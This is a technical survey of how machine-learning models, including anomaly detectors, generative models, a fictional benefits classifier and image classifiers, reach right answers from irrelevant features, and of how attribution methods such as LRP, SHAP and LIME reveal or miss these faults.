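A threshold turns the score into a decision. The researchers evaluated these decisions with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of defects caught). D2Neighbors scored above 0.9 on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, which is surprisingly good for a method that only compares pixels. The researchers used these five categories for the rest of the study.

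### Dividing the score among pixels and frequencies

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) is an attribution method that divides a network's output among its inputs by passing shares of the output backwards, one layer at a time. It needs only one backward pass, whereas Shapley values average over many combinations of inputs.

D2Neighbors has two layers to pass through. At the soft minimum, LRP gives training image j the share

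R_j = o(x) · exp(−γ·d_j) / Σ_i exp(−γ·d_i).

In the example, the nearer image receives 5.04 of the 5.3 and the farther one receives 0.25. LRP then divides each R_j among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. If a pixel accounts for a tenth of d_j, it receives a tenth of R_j. A pixel's value in the heatmap is the sum of its shares over all training images.

A heatmap shows where the score comes from, but not whether the detector is responding to a broad stain or to fine grain. To distinguish these, the researchers inserted a *discrete cosine transform*, followed by its inverse, in front of the distance layer. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe broad shading, and high-frequency waves describe changes between neighbouring pixels. The inverse undoes the transform, so every score stays the same, but LRP can now divide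 the score among waves as well as pixels.

Let δ be the difference x − u_j and v_k the pattern of wave k, scaled to length 1. The part of the squared distance that belongs to pixel i and wave k is

δ_i · v_ki · (v_k · δ),

where v_ki is the wave's value at pixel i and the last factor measures how much of the wave the difference contains. For an image with only two pixels, the waves are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the pixels differ from a training image by 3 and 1, the squared distance of 10 divides as follows:

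| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| High frequency | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The negative entry arises because the high-frequency wave reduces the difference at pixel 2, from 2 to 1. The totals are never negative.

### Right answers from irrelevant detail

The heatmaps attributed most of the score to the actual defects, but a "non-negligible part" came from irrelevant background pixels. The frequency analysis traced this part mainly to high frequencies, which contained the border of the bottle, printed text on the capsule, specks on the pill, the stripes of the wood and the individual hairs of the toothbrush. The defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the researchers' institute, makes the stronger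 claim that the scores of popular models are largely supported by irrelevant high frequencies.

When a model gets the right answer from the wrong features, machine-learning researchers call it the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small changes in its handler's expression and posture. Earlier work, such as *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), concerned supervised models, which learn from labelled answers.

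To test the explanation, Kauffmann and colleagues changed the method for shrinking the photographs. The original method, nearest-neighbour resizing, keeps some pixels and discards the rest, which turns fine texture into noise. The replacement blends neighbouring pixels, which removes much of that noise. They trained the detector on images from the first method and tested it on images from the second, as would happen if someone improved the software after installation.

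F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent. If we treat these averages as coming from a single test set, precision hardly changed, from about 0.88 to 0.87, so the detector got worse mainly because it missed more defects rather than raising more false alarms.

### How a cleaner image hides a defect

For example, suppose the score is the squared distance to one good image. A defect changes 10 pixels by 1 each, and noise changes another 10,000 background pixels by 0.03 each. The defect contributes 10 × 1² = 10 and the background 10,000 × 0.03² = 9, for a score of 19. If smoothing cuts the background difference to 0.01 per pixel, the background contributes only 1.

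| Product | Defect | Background | Score | Alarm at 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, noisy image | 10 | 9 | 19 | yes |
| Good, noisy image | 0 | 9 | 9 | no |
| Defective, smoothed image | 10 | 1 | 11 | no |
| Good, smoothed image | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The defect is as visible as before, but its score had passed the threshold of 15 only because of the noise. The detector can fail even if the training images aren't smoothed. If the noise comes equally from the new image and the training image, and only the new image loses its noise, the background contribution falls by half, to 4.5. The score is then 14.5, so the detector still misses the defect.

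In this example, lowering the threshold to 6 would make every decision correct again. The factory could notice the problem without seeing a defect, because the scores of good products would drop from 9 to 1. An alarm triggered only by high scores would not respond to that drop. Kauffmann and colleagues accept that users could adjust thresholds whenever conditions change, but they prefer to repair the detector, because otherwise every system built on it would need its own adjustment.

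Noise can also cause errors that no threshold can fix. A good product whose background differs by 0.045 would score 20.25, higher than the defective product's score in the noisy image.

### Other distances, PatchCore and a repair

How much the background adds to the score, compared with the defect, depends on how the detector measures distance. D2Neighbors can add up the differences themselves (ℓ1), their squares (ℓ2) or their fourth powers (ℓ4). For the noisy defective product, the background contributes 300 of the 310 points under ℓ1, 9 of 19 under ℓ2 and about 0.008 of 10.008 under ℓ4. We would therefore expect smoother images to harm ℓ1 most and ℓ4 least, which is what the researchers found.

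They also tested PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector. It passes an image through a network already trained on a large set of other photographs and collects the network's activations for each small patch. It then finds the distance from each patch to the most similar one in a stored collection from good products. The largest of these distances is the image's score, so small differences in other patches do not raise it.

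As a repair, the researchers blurred each detector's input images over 11 × 11 pixels during both training and use. The table gives the average F1 over the five categories.

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Original, with blur | Smoother, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
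| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The averages hide large differences between products. The ℓ1 version's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.45 on capsules, which lay on a rough surface that produced noise all over the image. The ℓ2 version's fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on wood but only from 0.92 to 0.91 on pills. PatchCore did worst on toothbrushes, where its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that smoothing made the thin bent hairs that count as defects too faint to register in PatchCore's features.

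That explanation points to a weakness in the resizing test, because smoother resizing might hurt a detector by weakening the defects, not just by removing irrelevant noise. The ℓ4 version's drop also suggests that background noise isn't the only cause, since noise of the size in the example would barely affect that version. The blur provides better evidence. It removes fine detail from every image, yet F1 on the original images stayed about the same or improved, so the detectors didn't need the high frequencies to find the defects in these categories. The same blur might hide finer defects, such as hairline cracks, on other products.

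### Why more good products would not help

A supervised classifier usually picks up a Clever Hans strategy from its data. In BIFOLD's example, a classifier can learn to look for a watermark if most photographs of horses carry one. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the anomaly detectors' fault comes more from the model than from the data. Nothing in the photographs of good products links fine grain to defects. D2Neighbors responds to grain because its formula counts every difference, and it has no adjustable weights, so it can't learn that some differences are harmless. These detectors have no mechanism for learning to filter out irrelevant frequencies, as supervised networks often do.

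A larger training set doesn't help a fixed distance formula separate defects from noise. Noise differs from photograph to photograph, so even the closest of a million good images will have different grain across thousands of pixels. Labelled defects could show which frequencies matter, but the formula would still need adjustable weights to use that information.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had already made this argument mathematically for kernel density estimation, a method whose score is also a soft minimum of squared distances. In images with many pixels, the squared distances d_j from a new image to the training images tend to be nearly equal. When they are, the exponentials and the logarithm in the formula are approximately linear, so the soft minimum is approximately the ordinary average of the d_j. This average equals ‖x −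 x̄‖² plus a constant, where x̄ is the average training image. The detector therefore flags whatever differs from the average good product. On wood, its heatmaps highlighted the natural stripes far more than the real defect, which was a set of small holes.

The same paper found different faults in two other designs. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct good images, and its score is the reconstruction error. On one contaminated bottle, it reconstructed the large contamination fairly well, and its high score came from fine details near the rim. A deep one-class model, which measures distance among a network's activations, based its decision about an open zipper mostly on the edge between the fabric and the white background.

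Kauffmann and colleagues measured such cases with a Clever Hans score, which is detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy. Detection accuracy is the AUROC as a percentage, and explanation accuracy is the similarity, also as a percentage, between the heatmap and a human outline of the defect. Kernel density estimation had a detection accuracy of 94.7 on wood but an explanation accuracy of only 32.1, so its Clever Hans score was 62.6. The score depends on the heatmaps being faithful to the detector, and an accurate detector that responds to one corner of a large defect would also get a high score. Combining the three designs gave better results than using them individually, because their faults partly cancelled.

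The model's role can't be fully separated from the data's. Coarse resizing created much of the noise in the 2024 experiments, and someone could have removed it from the data. But the detector would not have learned from the data alone that this noise should be removed. The blur worked because researchers already knew which frequencies to discard.

### Text on X-rays and logos on trucks

The 2024 paper found similar problems in *representation learning*, in which a network learns general-purpose features without labels for the eventual task. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions. People can then train small classifiers on its features, and any fault in those features may pass to every classifier.

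The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The X-rays came from a single hospital source, which had only negative cases, and a mixed public collection. On the test set, the classifier labelled 14 per cent of negative X-rays as positive. All these errors were in the mixed collection, where it mislabelled 10 of 25 negative images, or 40 per cent. The overall rate was lower because it made no errors on the 45 negative images from the hospital.

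To find out why, they used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. PubMedCLIP rated pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both carried written annotations. The analysis didn't require knowing where the images came from.

The original CLIP relied on text too. Its similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the corner of both. When the researchers added such a logo to every truck image, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent, and more than half of its errors were images wrongly labelled "garbage truck". A fire engine with that logo is an inconsistent input. Removing the five internal feature maps that responded most to text restored the accuracy to 85.0 per cent, but removing twenty was too many and lowered it to 81.2 per cent.

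### Generative models that prefer the wrong images

D2Neighbors gave smoother images lower anomaly scores even when those images showed defects. Several years earlier, researchers had seen a related failure in generative models, which learn a probability density p(x) over images. An old proposal for detecting unfamiliar inputs was to train such a model on ordinary images and reject any input with a low density, or *likelihood*.

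Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. The model averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on the house numbers. Each image contains 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, a likelihood ratio of about 2^3300. Two other types of generative model made the same mistake, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't help. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

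Their explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. To see why less variation matters, suppose the 3,072 numbers in each training image are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. The logarithm of its density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared numbers. That half-sum averages 1,536 for training images but only 384 for lower-contrast images whose numbers have mean 0 and variance 1/4, so even a perfect model assigns the lower-contrast images a higher density.

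An image of all zeros has the highest density, but it almost never occurs because the sum of squares in a training image is nearly always within a few hundred of 3,072. The all-zero image is therefore not *typical*. Nalisnick and others later proposed testing for typicality instead of density.

Researchers have offered several other explanations, which Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, review. Some blame networks that learn local correlations between pixels instead of the content of the image. Others blame errors in the learned density, or point out that simple images, which compress into small files, receive higher likelihoods. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula that makes the role of simplicity explicit. If P is the training distribution,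 Q the unfamiliar one and M the model, the average log-likelihood on P minus the average on Q equals

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H, the entropy, measures how varied a distribution is. For the dull images above, the terms are about 977 − 0 − 2,129 = −1,152. The model fits the dull images badly, as it should, but their low entropy outweighs the misfit.

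Kim and Yoon tested this by adding slight noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose from a very low value to almost 1. In real use, the unfamiliar images aren't labeled in advance, so their method adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training set, as measured by a separate, pretrained network. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the generative model only the noise. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the similarity measure, so its success is little evidence that likelihood can detect unfamiliar content.

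### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

Newer generative models still have this problem. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed the bias towards simple images in rectified flow models, another recent type. The problem also occurs with brain recordings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), completely flat segments received the highest likelihoods, although a disconnected electrode might produce the same flat line.

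Likelihood works better on the features of a pretrained network than on raw pixels. When Ding and colleagues trained their diffusion model on such features, likelihood separated CIFAR-10 from the house numbers. On a larger benchmark, the average AUROC was 0.93 with features from one network but only 0.64 with those from another. Järve, Haavel and Kull also got competitive results this way in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). They proved that likelihood gives the best possible ranking if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space. House numbers are not spread evenly over pixel space, but cluster where the CIFAR-10 model's density is high.

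Li and colleagues object that likelihood is the wrong measure of unfamiliarity even when the model is good. To decide whether x is unfamiliar, we need to compare its density under the training distribution with its density under the unfamiliar one, and a generative model supplies only the first. Suppose familiar data have mean 0, unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both are normal with variance 1. Likelihood under the correct model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the data badly but reaches 0.92, because it assigns lower likelihood to larger values. Li and colleagues also found that making a density model of real image features worse steadily improved detection.

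The failure seems to be rare in tables of ordinary measurements. Kim and colleagues tested a likelihood detector on 47 such datasets, and its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest of 14 methods. They attribute this to the tables having fewer columns, usually under 100, with weaker correlations between them. They count a failure only if most other detectors do clearly better, so a dataset on which nearly every method does badly doesn't count.

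The entropy formula explains the ordering once a model's densities are known, but not why such different networks learn densities that favour simple images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) says earlier work left this question open. It found the same preference within CIFAR-10, where many separately trained models gave the highest densities to images with smooth backgrounds and little fine detail.

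## A benefits classifier with known rules, and what explanations say about it

The inspection systems learned only from good products. Labelled defects could have taught a more flexible model which differences matter, but negative examples help only if they cover the mistakes a network would otherwise make. An early experiment with a fictional welfare benefit shows this. The researcher wrote the benefit's rules himself, so he could check whether a network had learned them.

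Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a payment for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five yearly contributions.
3. The applicant is married to the patient.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
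5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

Each case had 64 inputs, of which 12 affected the result and 52 were random numbers. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. To produce an ineligible case, a program picked one condition to fail, using each condition equally often, and filled in the other details at random. Three networks of different depths correctly classified between 98.75 and 99.25 per cent of 2,000 new cases from the same program.

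### Testing one condition at a time

Bench-Capon then built cases that satisfied five conditions and varied only the details relevant to the sixth. For the age condition, he varied age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both men and women. A correct network would switch from "no" to "yes" at 60 for women and 65 for men. Two of the networks accepted applicants of any age. The third network's answers depended somewhat on age, but it accepted people far too young and put the thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. All three ignored the distance condition.

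A rough calculation shows how a network can ignore two of the six conditions and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose it applies the other four correctly but treats the age and distance conditions as always met. It correctly rejects the 800 cases that the program built to fail one of the four. The remaining 400 ineligible cases fail on age or distance, but their other details are random, so each of the four conditions also fails in about half of them. Only about 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 cases meet all four and are wrongly accepted. The network is therefore right on about 2,375 of the 2,400 cases, or 99 per cent.

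The negative examples were probably even less informative than this. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, rebuilt the task and published the range of every input. With those ranges, applicants with randomly drawn details meet the contributions condition only 19 per cent of the time and the capital condition only 30 per cent. So only about 9 of the 1,200 ineligible cases fail exactly one condition, and about one fails on distance alone. A network that accepted every applicant who failed exactly one condition would still be right on 99.6 per cent of such data.

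So although half of the training data were negative examples, almost none of them failed only one condition. If an applicant is too young, has missed three contributions and isn't married to the patient, the network can correctly answer "no" from any one of those facts. Useful negative examples are applicants whom the network would wrongly accept, just as Karbasi and colleagues' detection method needs invalid strings that the model can produce.

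Bench-Capon confirmed the explanation by making new ineligible cases that each failed exactly one condition. The original networks classified only 72 to 77 per cent of these correctly. He then retrained the networks on cases of this kind. The deepest one never learned the task, but the other two reached 98 per cent accuracy. These two now applied the correct five-year age gap between men and women, but accepted both 15 years too early. Their answers changed at a distance of about 40 miles.

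On the original kind of test, the retrained networks scored 99.00 and 99.25 per cent, almost the same as before. So that test couldn't show which networks had learned better rules.

### More data or better negative examples

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. They used both kinds of ineligible case, those with random further failures ("mixed") and those that fail exactly one condition ("single"). The table gives the percentage of right answers for networks with one hidden layer.

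| Training cases | Mixed-failure test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, mixed | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400, single | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000, mixed | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000, single | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

A network that accepts everybody would score 42.5 per cent on the age test and 50 per cent on the distance test, so the network in the top row had learned almost nothing about distance. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. By the calculation above, those 50,000 cases include only about 22 that fail on distance alone, whereas the 2,400 cases with single failures include 200. The network trained on the smaller set learned much better rules, but it scored lower on the mixed-failure test, 96.1 per cent to 99.8, so anyone choosing between the two by that test would have picked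 the one with the worse rules.

Networks can learn the missing conditions. In a simplified version with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant inputs, networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98 per cent on both separate tests, even after training on mixed failures. With only two conditions, about 11,000 of the 25,000 ineligible cases fail exactly one. Steging, Schomaker and Verheij similarly found in *The XAI paradox* that networks averaged at least 98 per cent on conditions such as "an odd number of these inputs are true" when the data contained no other condition.

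The same fault appeared with real law. Steging and colleagues wrote part of Dutch tort law as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about a third of the possible cases, were 98 to 99 per cent accurate on an ordinary test. One condition is that the law can hold the person responsible for the act. When only this condition failed, the correct output was 0, but the deepest networks gave 0.875 on average. Networks trained on 5,000 examples, which covered nearly every case, made almost no mistakes.

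Bench-Capon thought that the negative examples in real records might mostly resemble the single failures, because people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply, though he noted that this assumes applicants understand the rules. Steging and colleagues regard the mixed cases as more realistic because nobody controls how the failures combine. The kind of negative example probably differs between benefits, and an office that doesn't know its own rules can't tell from the accuracy score which kind its records contain.

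*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* turns the experiment into a general method, which it compares to unit testing, the practice of checking each part of a program separately. Developers first check that a model is accurate overall. Experts then write sets of test cases in which only one condition decides the answer, and the developers test the model on each set. The method works with any kind of model, but it can find a missing condition only if somebody knows that the condition exists.

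Other learning programs missed different conditions. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe one that found an accurate set of rules with no mention of contributions. Another program let an expert explain why it had misclassified particular cases, which gave it information that the labels alone had not. After six such explanations, its rules were correct except for a slightly wrong distance threshold.

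### What SHAP and LIME found in the same networks

If nobody knows the conditions, an explanation of the network might reveal them. Bench-Capon tried this in 1993 by training a network in reverse, to predict an applicant's details from the decision. Inputs associated with one decision stood out, such as being married to the patient. Distance and patient type ranked below two of the irrelevant inputs. They did not stand out because an eligible applicant can live near or far and visit either kind of patient, as long as the combination is right.

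*Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) tried two newer methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each input contributes to the output. Both can explain any model that can be queried for outputs, whereas relevance propagation works through a network's layers. The researchers explained the networks' decisions on 500 mixed-failure cases and ranked the inputs by their average effect.

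SHAP revealed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 mixed cases. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 most important inputs, and distance ranked among the irrelevant numeric inputs. A low rank does not always indicate a fault, though. Gender matters only for applicants between 60 and 65, so its average effect should be small even in a perfect network.

For the network trained on 50,000 mixed cases, SHAP ranked patient type and distance high and the irrelevant inputs low. This ranking was sensible, but the network was right on only 64 per cent of the distance test and 60 per cent of the age test. It used the relevant inputs wrongly. Steging and colleagues concluded that neither high accuracy nor a sensible ranking guarantees that a network has learned the right rules. The LIME explanations they checked were consistent with the SHAP results.

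A ranking shows how much each input matters, but not how the network combines it with others. Suppose two networks see only patient type and distance. One applies the distance condition correctly, while the other applies it backwards and accepts exactly the people it should reject. The Shapley values of the two networks have opposite signs but the same sizes, so ranking the inputs by size gives the same result for both.

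The choice of cases probably hid the fault too. About 250 of the 500 cases were ineligible, and we would expect only about two of those to fail exactly one condition. So the explanations mostly described the network's behaviour on cases it got right.

### Shapley values and two ways to leave out an input

SHAP and LIME estimate what an input contributes by changing some inputs and holding others fixed. If the inputs are related, this can create combinations that never occur. Whether a method detects a fault can depend on how it handles these combinations, as the valve model shows.

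Suppose a model f has d inputs, and let v(S) be its average output when we know only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. Imagine learning the inputs one at a time, in random order. The last bracket is the change in the average output when we learn input i after those in S, and the weight is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before it. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to f(x) − v(∅), the difference between the model's output and its average output when we know nothing.

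With two inputs, the formula becomes

φ_1 = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

To calculate v({1}), we need values for the missing sensor 2. The *independent* version, also called marginal or interventional, draws them from the training data regardless of sensor 1's reading. The *conditional* version draws them only from cases where sensor 1 has its current reading.

Take the valve model with weights (0.2, 0.4) and the ordinary input (1, 2), and suppose that open and shut valves are equally common in training. Then v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 1 in both versions. In the independent version, sensor 2 reads 2 or −2 with equal probability whatever sensor 1 reads. The outputs on (1, 2) and (1, −2) are 1 and −0.6, so v({1}) = 0.2. Similarly, the outputs on (1, 2) and (−1, 2) are 1 and 0.6, so v({2}) = 0.8. This gives

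φ_1 = ½ · 0.2 + ½ · (1 − 0.8) = 0.2,

and φ_2 = 0.8. The independent version exposes the model's reliance on sensor 2, and it does so by using the impossible inputs (1, −2) and (−1, 2).

In the conditional version, if sensor 1 reads 1, sensor 2 must read 2, so v({1}) = 1. By the same argument, v({2}) = 1. Both Shapley values are then ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5, and the reliance on sensor 2 disappears.

The same calculation for other weights that fit the training data shows how general this is:

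| Weights (w1, w2) | Independent version (φ_1, φ_2) | Conditional version (φ_1, φ_2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

An exact calculation of conditional Shapley values uses only outputs on inputs inside the support, where all four models agree. It therefore gives them the same explanation, although they disagree about what to do when the sensors conflict. More generally, exact conditional Shapley values cannot reveal a difference between models that appears only outside the support.

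### The dispute over impossible inputs

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the disagreement between researchers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and they recommend the independent version for almost every purpose. In the valve model with weights (1, 0), for example, the conditional version gives half the credit to a sensor that the model ignores.

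Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. They object that the independent version evaluates a model where there is no data, and that it can produce implausibly large attributions for strongly correlated inputs. With the weights (−1, 1), for example, the independent version gives −1 to one sensor and 2 to the other on an ordinary reading, though the two always agree and the output is only 1. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, adds that a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises the independent version for overemphasising a model's algebra at the expense of the statistics of its data.

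The two versions serve different purposes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends the conditional version for finding out which inputs carry information about a prediction in data like the training data. For that purpose, 0.5 and 0.5 are sensible values for the valve, since either sensor alone is enough to predict the model's output. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor breaks needs the independent version, because the output on (1, −2) matters a great deal to her.

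The objection about practical relevance therefore depends on where the model will be used. If two inputs are tied by definition, such as a person's age and year of birth on a fixed date, conflicts between them may matter only when someone enters the data wrongly. The readings of two sensors, by contrast, are tied only as long as both sensors work. A method that never examines the model on inconsistent inputs can't find its errors on them.

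Each version also has practical weaknesses. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the conditional version inherits errors from its estimate of how the inputs depend on each other, which is hard to make when there are many inputs. The independent version needs no such estimate, but it creates strange inputs that a dishonest developer could exploit by building a classifier that discriminates against real applicants but not artificial ones. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which SHAP and LIME gave harmless-looking explanations for biased classifiers.

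Qiu and colleagues focus mainly on images. LIME hides parts of an image, and a classifier may respond confidently to the resulting grey patches, which would distort the explanation. They therefore multiply the classifier's output on each altered image by a score between 0 and 1 for how closely that image resembles the original data. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on an image with a score of 0.2, the explanation uses 0.18. They report clear improvements for LIME and two related methods. But this correction would hide the valve's fault, because the conflicting readings that expose it would receive scores near zero.

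### Signals that cancel and signals that are absent

Attribution methods based on gradients have a different problem with conflicting signals. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as the larger of 0 and 0.9·x1 − x2. Here x1 = 1 means chest pain, and x2 = 1 means that the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both signs, the unit computes −0.1 and outputs 0. A small change to either input leaves the output at 0, so both gradients are zero. Gradient-based methods therefore assign no importance to either sign, even though the output would have been 0.9 without the second.

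Shapley values handle this case better because they show the conflict. If we replace missing inputs with 0, they give +0.45 to the chest pain and −0.45 to the other sign. Dejl and colleagues found that an average of 49 per cent of neurons in the fully connected networks they examined took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods miss. In early experiments, they also found that the size of such conflicts changes on out-of-distribution inputs, in ways that depend on how the inputs differ from the training data.

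A model can also rely on something being absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found that an image classifier recognises an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks another breed's snout. A heatmap of a setter can't highlight the missing snout. To find such rules, they calculate the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, whose snouts lower the score. As with the benefits networks, the explanation reveals the rule only on suitably chosen inputs.

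### Can people find an unknown fault with explanations?

Even a faithful explanation helps only if somebody recognises the fault it shows. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with faults they had created. In one experiment, they put every bird in the training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and the heatmaps correctly highlighted them.

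The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of heatmap were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended that model.

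Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels and one tested on breeds it had never seen. They did so mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong, and rarely because of the heatmaps. Looking for wrong predictions would not reveal the faults in the benefits networks, whose answers on ordinary cases are almost always right. The researchers caution that people may rely less on the predictions when they know less about the subject than they do about dogs.

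The heatmaps also didn't reliably show when an input was unfamiliar to the network. Adebayo and colleagues took pictures of clothing and compared the heatmaps from a network trained on clothing with those from networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. Many looked alike, although their rankings of individual pixels were often almost unrelated. Someone looking at a heatmap could easily miss that the network had not been trained on clothing.

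A second experiment tested what happens when people don't know which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to pictures of other classes changed the prediction to the class it was planted in more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

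They then showed 200 people models that classify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of two groups was warned about possible misleading signals. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw how strongly the model depended on concepts named in advance (a method called TCAV), and some saw the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

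| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but influential training pictures lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount. This suggests that the pictures made people more cautious in general rather than helping them find the fault. Only people who were warned and saw the named concepts rejected the faulty model, and the named-concept method can test for a tag only if somebody has already thought of tags.

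Measurements made without participants suggest why the task is so hard. Heatmaps usually highlighted a visible signal, such as a tag, when the picture contained it, but they often highlighted the tag even for models that didn't rely on it. They did not reliably reveal reliance on a blurred background. If a tester has only pictures without the tag, the heatmap can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to add the suspected signal to a picture and compute the heatmap for the class they think it favours.

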